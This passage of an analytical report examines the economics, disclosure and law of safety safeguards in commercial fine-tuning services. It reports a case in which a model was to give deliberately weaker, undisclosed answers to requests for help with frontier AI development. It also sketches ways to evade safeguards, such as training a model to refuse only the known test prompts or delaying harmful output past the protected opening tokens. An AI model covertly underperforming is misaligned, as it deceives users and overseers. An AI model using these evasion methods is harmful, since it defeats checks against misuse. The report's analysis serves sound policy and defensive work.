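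The second stage measures what happens when customers use the models. The provider groups customers by type of task and number of requests, then randomly assigns one of the two models to each customer within each group, so that both halves of the trial contain a similar mix. The trial runs for, say, three months, and the provider hides the assignment from customers and support staff. Prices, hosting and the starting model stay the same for everyone. Random assignment balances the other causes in the table above, apart from chance differences, so a difference in churn or complaints is evidence about the regularizer.

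Both kinds of model must pass the same release check, and the provider should monitor the ordinary models closely while they are in use. Some ordinary models will fail the check, but the provider should keep those customers in the analysis because they are the ones a regularizer would have helped. They would keep the starting model during the trial, and their results would count towards the ordinary group.

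The main outcome should be the cost per correct task. For a job like ticket sorting, the provider can estimate the difference in errors by silently running the second model on the same tickets. When both models choose the same department, they are both right or both wrong, so reviewers need to check only a random sample of the tickets on which the models disagree. For the firm in the example, running the second model would add $72.50 a month in usage. Written replies need a different method, such as having reviewers grade both answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

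Detecting a change in churn would require a much larger trial. The provider would need about 2,200 customers in each group to detect a rise from 5% to 7% with the same reliability. A smaller provider could still record churn, but finding no difference would be only weak evidence that churn had not changed.

The results would apply most directly to the kinds of customers who agree to take part. Law firms, hospitals and moderation companies may refuse because their data is confidential, and they may also have the most to lose from a regularizer. The provider could make joining easier by letting these customers run the tests themselves and report only the scores.

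## Commercial reasons to weaken, keep or drop the safeguards

A provider that knows what a safeguard costs its customers still has to decide whether to change it. Loosening the safeguard pays when

added profit from customers > added expected loss from misuse, liability and damage to reputation.

The provider's expected loss from loosening the safeguards is the number of extra harmful models, times the chance that each one causes an incident, times the cost of an incident to the provider. Harm to other people counts only if the provider pays for it through lawsuits, fines or lost business. Loosening can therefore be profitable even when it does more harm than good overall.

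### A worked decision

The auditing experiment by Egler and colleagues provides realistic error rates for such a decision. If the hypothetical provider with 10,000 jobs loosens its auditor so that it wrongly flags 1% of legitimate jobs instead of 5%, the provider releases 396 more legitimate models and about 4 more harmful ones.

Suppose that each customer the check no longer blocks brings in $500 of profit, and that one harmful model in 1,000 causes an incident costing the provider $20 million. If the provider would otherwise have lost all 396 customers, loosening the check earns $198,000 and adds $80,000 of expected loss. But some of those customers would have cleaned their files and tried again. If the provider would have lost fewer than about 40% of them, loosening the check loses money on average.

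These dollar figures are invented, and even a provider would struggle to estimate the cost of incidents, because serious ones are rare. If one harmful model in 100 caused an incident, the expected loss would be $800,000, and loosening the safeguards would lose money even if keeping them drove away every blocked customer. Two sensible providers with the same error rates could therefore choose differently.

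Dissatisfied customers are more likely to leave when competition is stronger and less likely when switching takes more money or work. A customer that leaves a hosted service can take its training file but usually not the tuned weights, so it has to pay for training again, repeat its tests and perhaps rewrite its software.

Customers also can't easily see what a safeguard does. They won't reward a provider for removing a regularizer if they never notice the lost accuracy, or pay more for a model that still refuses harmful requests if they never test refusals. When services compete, a firm can train on the same file at two of them, but it will usually compare only the task scores. Competition should therefore make customers more sensitive to lost accuracy than to lost safety, which gives providers a reason to weaken safeguards.

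The provider usually has much less money at stake than the customer. The regularizer cost the ticket-sorting firm $11,500 a month, but if the firm left, the provider would lose at most $72.50 a month in usage fees, plus any later training fees. The provider would have a much stronger reason to drop the regularizer if it could charge extra for the more accurate model.

### Bargaining between the provider and the customer

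Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, treat customization as a joint venture between a company that builds a general model and a specialist that adapts it. In the terms used here, they are the provider and the customer. The two first agree that the provider will receive a share δ of the revenue. The provider then raises the model's performance from zero to α₀, at a cost of c₀α₀², and the customer raises it further to α₁, at a cost of c₁(α₁ − α₀)². In the simplest version, revenue equals the final performance. Each side invests until any further improvement would cost it more than its share of the extra revenue, which gives

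α₁ = δ/(2c₀) + (1 − δ)/(2c₁).

A customer with a smaller share of the revenue invests less in improving the model, so even a provider that could dictate the terms would not always take all the revenue. If the customer can improve the model at half the provider's cost (c₁ = c₀/2), the provider earns most by taking two-thirds of the revenue. When there are many potential customers, each one invests in improving the model, sells it as it is, or stays out of the deal.

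The 2023 model does not include safeguards, but we can represent a regularizer as an increase in c₁, the customer's cost of improving the model. Take c₀ = 1 and δ = 2/3. If the regularizer doubles c₁ from 0.5 to 1, final performance falls from 0.67 to 0.50, the provider's profit falls by a third and the customer's by a sixth. A provider that shares its customers' revenue therefore has a strong reason to look for a safeguard that reduces capability only slightly. A provider that charges by the token or the hour has less reason to do so, because it earns the same however many mistakes the model makes.

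*The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) adds safety to the model, along with a regulator that can set a minimum safety level for either side. In the simplest version, safety replaces performance, so revenue equals the final level of safety. The table applies the paper's formulas with c₀ = c₁ = 1 and revenue split evenly.

| Rule | Safety when the provider finishes | Final safety | Provider's profit | Customer's profit |
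|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.188 | 0.188 |
| Customer must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.005 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and customer must reach 1 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

A minimum safety level of 0.49 makes the product slightly less safe than having no rule, under which the two sides would have reached 0.50. The provider knows the customer will have to make up any shortfall, so it spends nothing on safety. In the paper's example, the two sides also renegotiate the split to maximise their joint profit. The provider then takes about 88% of the revenue, the customer's profit falls to zero, and the final safety is again 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that, with costs of this form, there is always some weak minimum on the customer alone that backfires, as long as both sides receive part of the revenue.

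Strong safety minimums for both the provider and the customer double the final safety and raise both profits. Mutual promises to invest more would not achieve this without a rule to make them binding, because once the provider had invested, the customer would earn more by breaking its promise. According to the paper, this may help explain why some companies call for regulation.

A larger version of the economic model includes performance as well as safety, and work on one can make the other more expensive. If only the customer has to meet a safety minimum, the provider invests in performance and leaves safety to the customer. As the conflict between the two goals grows, the customer loses its reason to invest in performance. It spends on safety what it might have spent on teaching the AI its task, which is the closest the economic model comes to a capability cost.

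Three assumptions limit what the 2025 model implies for fine-tuning services. It assumes that customers can't lower an AI model's safety, whereas real fine-tuning often does so by accident. It also assumes that revenue rises with safety, as if buyers could see how safe a product was and paid more for safer ones. Finally, it includes only one provider, so it can't show whether competition leads providers to loosen their safeguards. The warning about weak rules probably depends least on these assumptions. If a law made only customers responsible for the safety of tuned models, a provider could well do less to make them safe.

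### Rivals that offer more control

The strongest competitive pressure to loosen safeguards probably comes from services that tune open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. These models are now good enough to replace closed ones for many jobs. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that in September 2026 the best open model scored three points below the best closed one on a general index of ability, at 60% of the price. Mozilla campaigns for open software, but it took the scores from an independent tester, Artificial Analysis. Mozilla also estimates that open models reach a given level of ability about four months after closed ones.

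Some of these services leave much of the training process to the customer. Together AI's *Together Post-Training* offers to turn models such as Qwen, GLM and Kimi into "custom models you own", with the customer writing the training loop. A diagram in Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) shows the customer supplying its own data, code, loss and rewards. A customer that writes the loss can leave out any safety penalty. The service could still constrain the weights or test the finished model, but hosted checks don't apply once the customer downloads the model and runs it on its own machines.

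A closed provider can match these services on price, but it can't give customers the same control without giving up some of its safeguards. The open services are also improving. In November 2026, Thinking Machines announced Inkling 2 Small, a model designed partly for customization, and promised to release its weights the following week. On an investment analysis task, the new model needed 75 training steps to match its predecessor's performance after 200, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI CTO推新模型，让用户自己训AI！创企估值被曝冲刺2600亿* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the company's own tests.

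Large customers have begun to use open models in this way. In August 2026 Harvey, an American company that makes AI tools for lawyers, launched its first in-house model, trained from the Chinese open model Kimi K3. 钛媒体's *OpenAI的“亲儿子”，想要用中国开源模型拿回自主权*, a Chinese article whose headline calls Harvey OpenAI's "own son", presents the move as an attempt to regain autonomy. Autonomy could just as easily mean freedom from a supplier's prices and model retirement dates as from its safeguards, so the case shows that a large customer can leave, but not that safeguards drove it away.

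Customers whose files are rejected or whose models are blocked add to the pressure to weaken or drop the safeguards. But many of the complaints on developer forums concern harmless data, faulty tests or unexplained decisions. A provider could address these complaints by making its checks more accurate and easier to understand, without letting more harmful jobs through.

### Reasons to keep the safeguards

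Many business customers want a model that refuses harmful requests. The operator of a tutoring chatbot for high school students, an example from Qi and colleagues, would have to answer to parents for what the chatbot wrote. Such a customer may not know how to test a model's refusals, so it has to rely on the provider's reputation. One widely reported failure could drive away customers whose own models had never caused trouble. Losing those customers is probably the largest part of the expected loss for a provider that sells mainly to cautious organisations.

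Safeguards also reduce the legal risk of hosting customers' models, and could help the provider show that it took reasonable care. A provider that gives customers the weights has less control over how they are used, and may also be less liable. Liability therefore gives a provider a reason to keep its safeguards while it hosts customers' models, but also a reason to stop hosting them.

Fines and investigations raise a provider's expected loss from misuse, while government restrictions on open models would leave customers with fewer alternatives. US policymakers debated banning open models in the weeks before Mozilla published its September report, but decided against it. Closed providers therefore still face competition from open models.

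A provider also has more to lose by loosening a safeguard if the law holds it responsible for a tuned model than if the law treats the customer as the developer. Laufer and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act and SB 1047, a failed California bill, both distinguish companies that build general models from those that adapt them. The EU law bases the distinction on the amount of computation, and the California bill also used the money invested.

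There is no public data on how large any of these costs are for a fine-tuning service. Microsoft doesn't let customers change its safety thresholds, which could be because it expects heavy losses from misuse or because it finds a single set of rules cheaper to run.

### Leaving the market

A provider can also stop selling fine-tuning. That makes sense when the same staff and computers could earn more on something else than the service earns even with the best choice of safeguards. Falling demand can bring a provider to that point without any increase in misuse, because designing and maintaining safety tests costs about as much for 1,000 customers as for 10,000, and the cost per customer rises as customers leave.

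OpenAI is closing its fine-tuning service in stages. It launched fine-tuning for GPT-3.5 in August 2023 and says thousands of organisations have since trained hundreds of thousands of models.

| Date | What ends |
|---|---|
| 7 May 2026 | New organisations can no longer use the service |
| 23 October 2026 | Several older models shut down, including tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4.1 nano |
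| 6 January 2027 | Existing customers can no longer start training jobs |
| 14 January 2027 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions shut down, including all tuned versions |

The October dates come from Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026). The 6 January deadline comes from an email that a customer posted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*. Sawers (2026) reports in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning* that OpenAI also decided to exclude existing customers who had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days.

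The last two dates leave customers very little time. A GPT-4.1 model trained on 6 January will work for eight days. OpenAI announced the January shutdown on 14 October, giving three months' notice, although its policy is to give at least six for generally available models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) reports that OpenAI gave no reason for the short notice. OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement, but customers will have no OpenAI model left to retrain on. The January date still stood on 4 December, when Digital Matters' *AI Model Deadlines, December 15 to January 22* (2026) was published.

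OpenAI explained why it was closing the service in an email to developers, which Sawers quotes. It said that newer models such as GPT-5.5 follow instructions and formats much better than earlier ones and that "prompt-based approaches are now cheaper and faster", so fewer uses require fine-tuning. This is plausible, because developers often fine-tuned models to teach them a fixed format, and a model that follows a format described in the prompt doesn't need that training.

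The quoted part of the email doesn't mention safety, so it offers no evidence that safeguards contributed to the decision. They may have, since their fixed costs would have been harder to justify as demand fell. In the forum thread *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, one customer suggests another reason, that OpenAI is short of computing power. Rinat Abdullin, an AI consultant whom Sawers quotes, says that fine-tuning works but is too expensive, risky and slow for both vendors and users, though he doesn't specify the risks in the quote.

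Thinking Machines Lab argues instead that few organisations customized models because no platform was versatile, reliable, fast and cheap enough, and that demand will grow now that better tools exist. Both companies have a commercial interest in their explanations, since OpenAI sells general models and Thinking Machines sells customization. Laurie Voss of Arize, which makes tools for monitoring AI systems, describes a split that would fit both explanations. A few companies with specialist teams, such as the coding firms Cursor and Cognition, are training models more than ever, while most others have turned to improving prompts, tools and tests.

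If Voss is right, the remaining fine-tuning customers will be better at detecting a loss of capability than the average customer was in 2023. They have held-out data and staff who can compare two training runs, and many could tune an open model themselves. A provider that wants their business will find it harder to impose a regularizer that noticeably reduces accuracy.

OpenAI's exit from fine-tuning will end its risk from misuse of tuned models once the last of them shuts down, but some customers will still need fine-tuning. A customer who tunes GPT-4.1 to play fictional characters says in *What will happen to the fine tuned projects on Open AI portal* that prompts and retrieved documents can't produce a consistent personality. If customers like this move to open-weight services with fewer checks, the risk of misuse will move to those services.

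### Microsoft's bid for the remaining customers

Microsoft sought OpenAI's fine-tuning customers before OpenAI announced the closure. On 26 February 2026, davevoutila (2026) wrote in *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* that Microsoft would be the only company offering to tune those two models from April. Microsoft promised that new customers who signed up by 31 March could keep training until at least the end of September 2026 and use their tuned models until 31 March 2027, eleven weeks after OpenAI shuts down its own versions. For the larger GPT-4.1 models, Microsoft promised a year of use after training ends, whereas OpenAI will end training and use within eight days of each other.

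The offer also made switching easier, because customers could reuse the code they had written for OpenAI's service, though they would still have to upload their data and train again. In April, Microsoft (2026) announced cheaper training for o4-mini in more than 13 regions and a wider choice of models to grade answers during reinforcement fine-tuning. OpenAI's customers also had other options. Sawers notes that Google still offers fine-tuning for Gemini, and Amazon for Anthropic's Claude.

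In its February post, Microsoft competes on how long customers can keep their models and doesn't mention safeguards, so the post is not an example of a provider loosening a safeguard to win business. Such a case would be hard to recognise from outside, because customers would see much the same thing if the provider had only corrected its mistaken blocks. In the worked decision, the stricter check caught 60 harmful jobs and wrongly blocked 495 legitimate ones. A new check might wrongly block only 99. If it still caught all 60 harmful jobs, the provider would have corrected mistakes, but if it caught only 56, the provider would have loosened the safeguard. In both cases, 396 more legitimate customers would get their models.

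Outsiders would need to know how many harmful jobs the check caught before and after the change to tell whether the provider had corrected it or loosened it. They would also need evidence of motive to conclude that the provider had loosened it to win business. The update that reportedly repaired OpenAI's faulty safety test looks like a correction, because the test had rejected an exact repeat of a job that had passed.

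Google and OpenAI sell security models, which are the nearest commercial parallel. These sales are a sign that some customers want different restrictions and that providers will openly sell models that have them, but they are not evidence that a provider has weakened a safeguard on fine-tuning.

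## How much to tell customers

A customer who receives only the finished model can't tell whether a safeguard has made the model less accurate, so the customer depends on what the provider discloses. Five large providers disclose a good deal about forbidden content in their public guides and policies, but very little about lost accuracy.

### What providers disclose now

OpenAI and Microsoft give the most detail about their safety checks. Both name the categories they test and say which ones a model failed, but neither promises to reveal by how much.

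The other three companies disclose less about fine-tuning itself. Google Cloud's *Tune Gemini models by using supervised fine-tuning* includes no safety check in its steps for creating and monitoring a job, though Google may run one without describing it there. AWS's *Responsible use*, written for the first version of Amazon's Nova models, lists the kinds of content Amazon tries to moderate and advises customers to reword prompts that trigger moderation. Thinking Machines Lab's *Model Acceptable Use Policy*, from July 2026, forbids customers from removing a model's built-in measures to produce prohibited content, but doesn't explain what those measures are.

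| | OpenAI | Microsoft | Google | Amazon | Thinking Machines |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguard exists | Yes, on files and models | Yes, on files and models | Not mentioned in the tuning steps | Yes, content moderation | Yes, unspecified measures |
| Categories | 13 | 4 | Not mentioned | 11 kinds of content | Prohibited uses only |
| Thresholds | Exist, no figures | Exist, no figures | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
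| Result for each job | Failed categories | Failed categories | Job status and tuning metrics | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Effect on accuracy | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | One test of optional data blending | Not mentioned |
| Notice of changes | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | For material changes to the policy |
| Appeal | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, but businesses can seek different settings | Not mentioned |

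The only entry on accuracy is the AWS test on comment sorting, and it concerns blending that customers choose for themselves.

Google's customers can already upload a validation file and, in a preview feature, have Google evaluate the tuned model automatically when the job ends. If Google used a regularizer, it could report any loss of capability there by also showing the score of a run without the regularizer.

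Customers also complain about changes made without notice. In the forum thread *Fine-tuning blocked*, one developer objects to spending time and money on a dataset "only to have the same data set blocked a month later". An announcement might have saved the developer from preparing the dataset, though it would still have been blocked.

### What silence costs customers

A firm that doesn't know about a regularizer will probably blame its own data for a disappointing model, because that is the part it controls. Two employees at the ticket-sorting firm might spend a week relabelling old tickets, which costs $2,400 at $30 an hour, and the firm would then pay for another training run. If the regularizer is limiting the model, most of that work is wasted.

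Customers who aren't told about a regularizer may also choose the wrong provider. This is unlikely if a firm trains on its own file at two services and compares the results, because it can pick the more accurate model without knowing why it is better. But a firm that relies on price lists and public scores for the starting models can't detect the difference, because those scores don't reflect how much each service will let the model learn.

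Undisclosed limits interfere with research too. When Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's service in 2023 to measure how fine-tuning on harmless data weakens refusals, they had to assume that it used ordinary fine-tuning. A hidden regularizer would have made ordinary fine-tuning look safer than it was, and nobody outside OpenAI could have corrected the figures.

Customers may have to tell their own users about a model's limitations, and they can't do that if their supplier hasn't disclosed them. Thinking Machines, for example, requires anyone who builds a product on its models to tell end users about known material limitations.

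### What an attacker could learn

The main argument for secrecy is that details of a safeguard help people train around it. This argument is stronger for some details than for others.

| Detail | Value to a legitimate customer | Value to an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| A regularizer exists | Explains a disappointing score | Little, since a failed attack would suggest it anyway |
| Average capability cost and its range | Helps in choosing a provider | Very little |
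| Categories tested | Shows which examples to review | Some, because it shows what the tests leave out |
| Category that a job failed | Helps in repairing the file | Some, if the attacker can keep trying |
| Exact pass threshold | Shows how far the model missed | A target to stay just below |
| Penalty weight and protected tokens | Almost none | Shows how to write data that the penalty barely affects |
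| Test prompts | Allows the customer to repeat the test | Allows training the model to refuse only those prompts |

An attacker learns little from the average accuracy loss because methods with similar losses can differ greatly in strength. In the PACT experiments on film reviews, Safe LoRA and PACT lowered accuracy by similar amounts, but only PACT gave much protection against harmful training data. An attacker who knew only the accuracy loss could not tell which method a provider was using.

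The parameters are much more useful to an attacker. Someone who knew that Constrained SFT mainly protects the first five tokens could try writing answers that open with the model's usual polite phrases and turn harmful at the sixth token. Against PACT, the attacker could look for compliant answers that avoid the 50 protected tokens.

Test prompts need the most protection. A model trained to refuse exactly those prompts could pass the check while answering every other harmful request.

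Thresholds fall in between, because an attacker may be able to find them by trial and error. If the attacker could control a model's failure rate precisely and the test had no noise, seven jobs would be enough to locate a threshold between 0 and 100% to within one point. Microsoft wouldn't charge for the jobs that failed. Real tests are noisy and a run of near misses looks suspicious, so secrecy still slows the attacker down. But a provider probably gains more from limiting repeated attempts than from hiding the threshold.

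Publishing the accuracy loss also carries the risk that buyers might choose whichever provider reports the smallest one, and the easiest way to report a small loss is to weaken the regularizer. A provider that publishes its accuracy loss should therefore publish a safety result from the same models beside it.

### The Claude Fable precedent

In a well-documented case, Anthropic told customers that it had limited Claude Fable 5, released on 9 June 2026, in sensitive fields. The limits apply while people use the model and don't alter a customer's training run, so the case is evidence about disclosure but not about how much a regularizer reduces accuracy.

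Fable 5 has the same weights as Claude Mythos 5, a version with some safeguards lifted that Anthropic gives only to vetted organisations. On Fable, classifiers (smaller AI systems that check each request) detect requests that involve cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or attempts to copy the model's abilities, and pass them to a weaker model, which at launch was Claude Opus 4.8. In its launch announcement, Anthropic named these fields, promised to tell users about every switch, and warned that the classifiers would sometimes catch harmless requests. It put the share of affected sessions at under 5%.

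Customers could also learn how much performance they lost in a switch. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), Fable scores about as well as Mythos where the classifiers don't trigger, and about as well as Opus 4.8 where they do. This is close to the comparison a fine-tuning customer needs, between the same model with and without the safeguard. Software developers also get a reason when a classifier blocks a request sent through the programming interface, because the response includes the category.

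Anthropic treated a fourth limit differently. Fable was to give deliberately weaker answers to requests for help developing frontier language models, without telling users. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* reproduces the original wording, which lists rewritten prompts and changes to the model's internal state among the possible methods. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Anthropic expected the limit to affect about 0.03% of traffic. Researchers and developers, including some who usually side with the company, objected within hours. About a day after the release, Anthropic apologised and said it would make the limit visible.

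The best practical argument for secrecy is the one Anthropic gave for hiding its limit. In a statement reprinted in Willison (2026), *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, the company wrote that "visible safeguards can be probed, so they have to be robust", which takes time. A hidden safeguard can be narrower, so it catches fewer harmless requests. In the same statement, Anthropic called hiding the limit a mistake.

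The episode suggests that customers can react strongly to a hidden limit even when it affects very few of them. But it doesn't show how much of the reaction was due to the concealment, because many critics also disliked the restriction itself. Willison welcomed the change but would have preferred Anthropic to drop the restriction.

Anthropic's later disclosures were more detailed, but not always more quantitative. The company suspended Fable on 12 June, after the US government imposed export controls, and restored it on 1 July with a stricter cybersecurity classifier. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) warns that the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, but doesn't quantify the increase. A companion post sorts cybersecurity work into four groups by risk. Writing malware is in the group that Fable should always block, and penetration testing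 (attacking a system with its owner's permission) is in the next group down. Fixing known flaws and analysing logs are in the group that Fable should allow. These lists help a security firm predict which of its tasks the classifier will disrupt, without giving attackers a numerical threshold to target.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (August 2026) reports that the model launched with almost all biology queries blocked and that an update cut biology-related switches by about 85% in testing. Without a starting rate, customers can't tell how many switches remain. If 4% of sessions had triggered a switch before the update, the new rate would be 0.6%, but if the starting rate was 1%, it would be 0.15%.

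Claude Opus 4.7, an earlier Anthropic model, is a closer parallel to a regularizer because the company tried to change what the model could do. Anthropic said in the model's announcement that during training it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" its cybersecurity abilities. The company gave no measurements of how well those efforts worked or of any harm to related skills. It invited security professionals to apply for a verification program, but while verification can exempt a customer from a classifier, it can't restore an ability that training has removed. A fine-tuning customer that needs an exemption from a regularizer would likewise need it before training.

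### What the law requires

Article 53 of the EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to give documentation to firms that build AI systems on them. The documentation must give those firms a good understanding of the model's capabilities and limitations. Annex XII lists the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, acceptable use policy, architecture, input and output formats, and information about the training data, but not accuracy lost to a safeguard.

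Customers could argue that a regularizer is a limitation they need to understand. The provider could reply that the duty covers the general model, not one customer's tuned copy, and that the Act protects trade secrets. The customers' argument seems reasonable for disclosing that a regularizer exists and what effect it typically has, but weak for disclosing the penalty weight.

Under the Act as adopted in 2024, this duty took effect on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine providers a year later. Amendments could change these terms, so companies should check the current text. Providers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market in August 2025. GPT-4.1 is one of these models, but OpenAI will retire it in January 2027, so its fine-tuning customers may never benefit from the rule.

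Fine-tuning could in principle make the customer a provider with its own duties. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 set the threshold at a third of the computation used to train the original model. If the customer can't find out that figure, the threshold is instead a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for the most powerful models. Training an eight-billion-parameter model on the ticket-sorting firm's 3 million tokens takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁷ operations, less than 1/200,000 of the lower fixed threshold. Ordinary customers are therefore far below the threshold, although the guidelines aren't binding on courts.

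The EU AI Act's most relevant rules are those for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. They require instructions that state the finished system's accuracy, but they don't require a comparison with a model trained without the safeguard. The rules were originally due to take effect in August 2026, and the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

In the United States, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable customer about something that matters to their decision. A provider would be taking a clear risk if it advertised "no loss of accuracy" without evidence, or if it published its customers' average improvement in a way that implied they were getting the full improvement possible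 from their data. Complete silence is harder to challenge, because the policy statement mainly addresses misleading claims and half-truths. Under the same statement, fine print may not correct a misleading impression, so a disclosure deep in a long technical document may not be enough.

Neither the EU duty to document general-purpose models nor the US rule on deception expressly requires a provider to measure or publish how much a safety regularizer reduces the performance of customers' models. A provider that makes no claims about accuracy can probably withhold the figure.

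### Three levels of disclosure

A provider that wants to go further than the law requires could disclose at three levels.

| Level | Contents | Who gains | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public statement | Existence of the regularizer, average cost, range and a safety result | Anyone choosing a provider, and researchers | Buyers reward the weakest safeguard |
| Report on each job | Scores of the customer's own model with and without the regularizer | The customer | Attackers use the reports to test their data |
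| Confidential details | Penalty weight, thresholds, test prompts and full results | Auditors and vetted customers, and indirectly everyone else | Leaks |

The public statement takes the least work per customer, since one study of a few hundred jobs can serve all of them. The statement should also describe the worst-affected tenth of customers, because an average would hide their losses. A provider could still make its results look better by picking easy jobs for the study. A random sample would prevent that, and an auditor could check that it was random.

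A customer learns much more from a report on its own job, but the report requires a second training run, and the size of the customer's test set limits how precise it can be. If the ticket-sorting firm had set aside 100 tickets for testing instead of 1,000, the confidence interval for a two-point loss would run from roughly −2.4 to 6.4 points, which is too wide to show whether there was any loss.

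These reports could also help an attacker, who could submit harmful questions and answers as the "customer's task" and learn from the difference between the two scores how well the regularizer had resisted the attack. The provider should screen the test file as carefully as the training file, limit the number of reports and delete the ordinary model after scoring it. Customers with sensitive but legitimate data would be the most likely to fail that screening, so they would need a human review to get a report.

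Confidential disclosure already happens in related areas. Anthropic let researchers at CAISI, a US government testing centre, examine Fable's safeguards before and after the June changes. AWS's *Amazon Nova now supports the customization of content moderation settings* (2025) describes a program in which businesses with an approved need can adjust moderation in four areas, while controls that protect children and privacy stay fixed. A fine-tuning service could offer vetted customers more information on similar terms. Vetting favours large organisations, though, because they have the staff to apply and wait. Auditors are better recipients for test prompts and penalty weights, because customers can do little with them.

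A provider that uses a regularizer has little reason to withhold the public statement, since it would give attackers almost nothing they could use. It could offer job reports on request to customers with enough test data, and keep the parameters for auditors. A public notice might read as follows, with invented figures:

> We add a safety regularizer when we train your model so that the model keeps refusing harmful requests. In our October test on 300 harmless customer jobs, the regularizer cut compliance with harmful requests from 18% to 4%. It also lowered task scores by 1.2 points on average, and by more than 4 points for one customer in ten. Scores fell most on jobs with unusual output formats. You can request a comparison on your own data or a human review. We announce changes 30 days ahead.

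The sentence about output formats may be the most useful to customers. A firm that uses unusual codes as labels would know to ask for a comparison before relabelling its archive.
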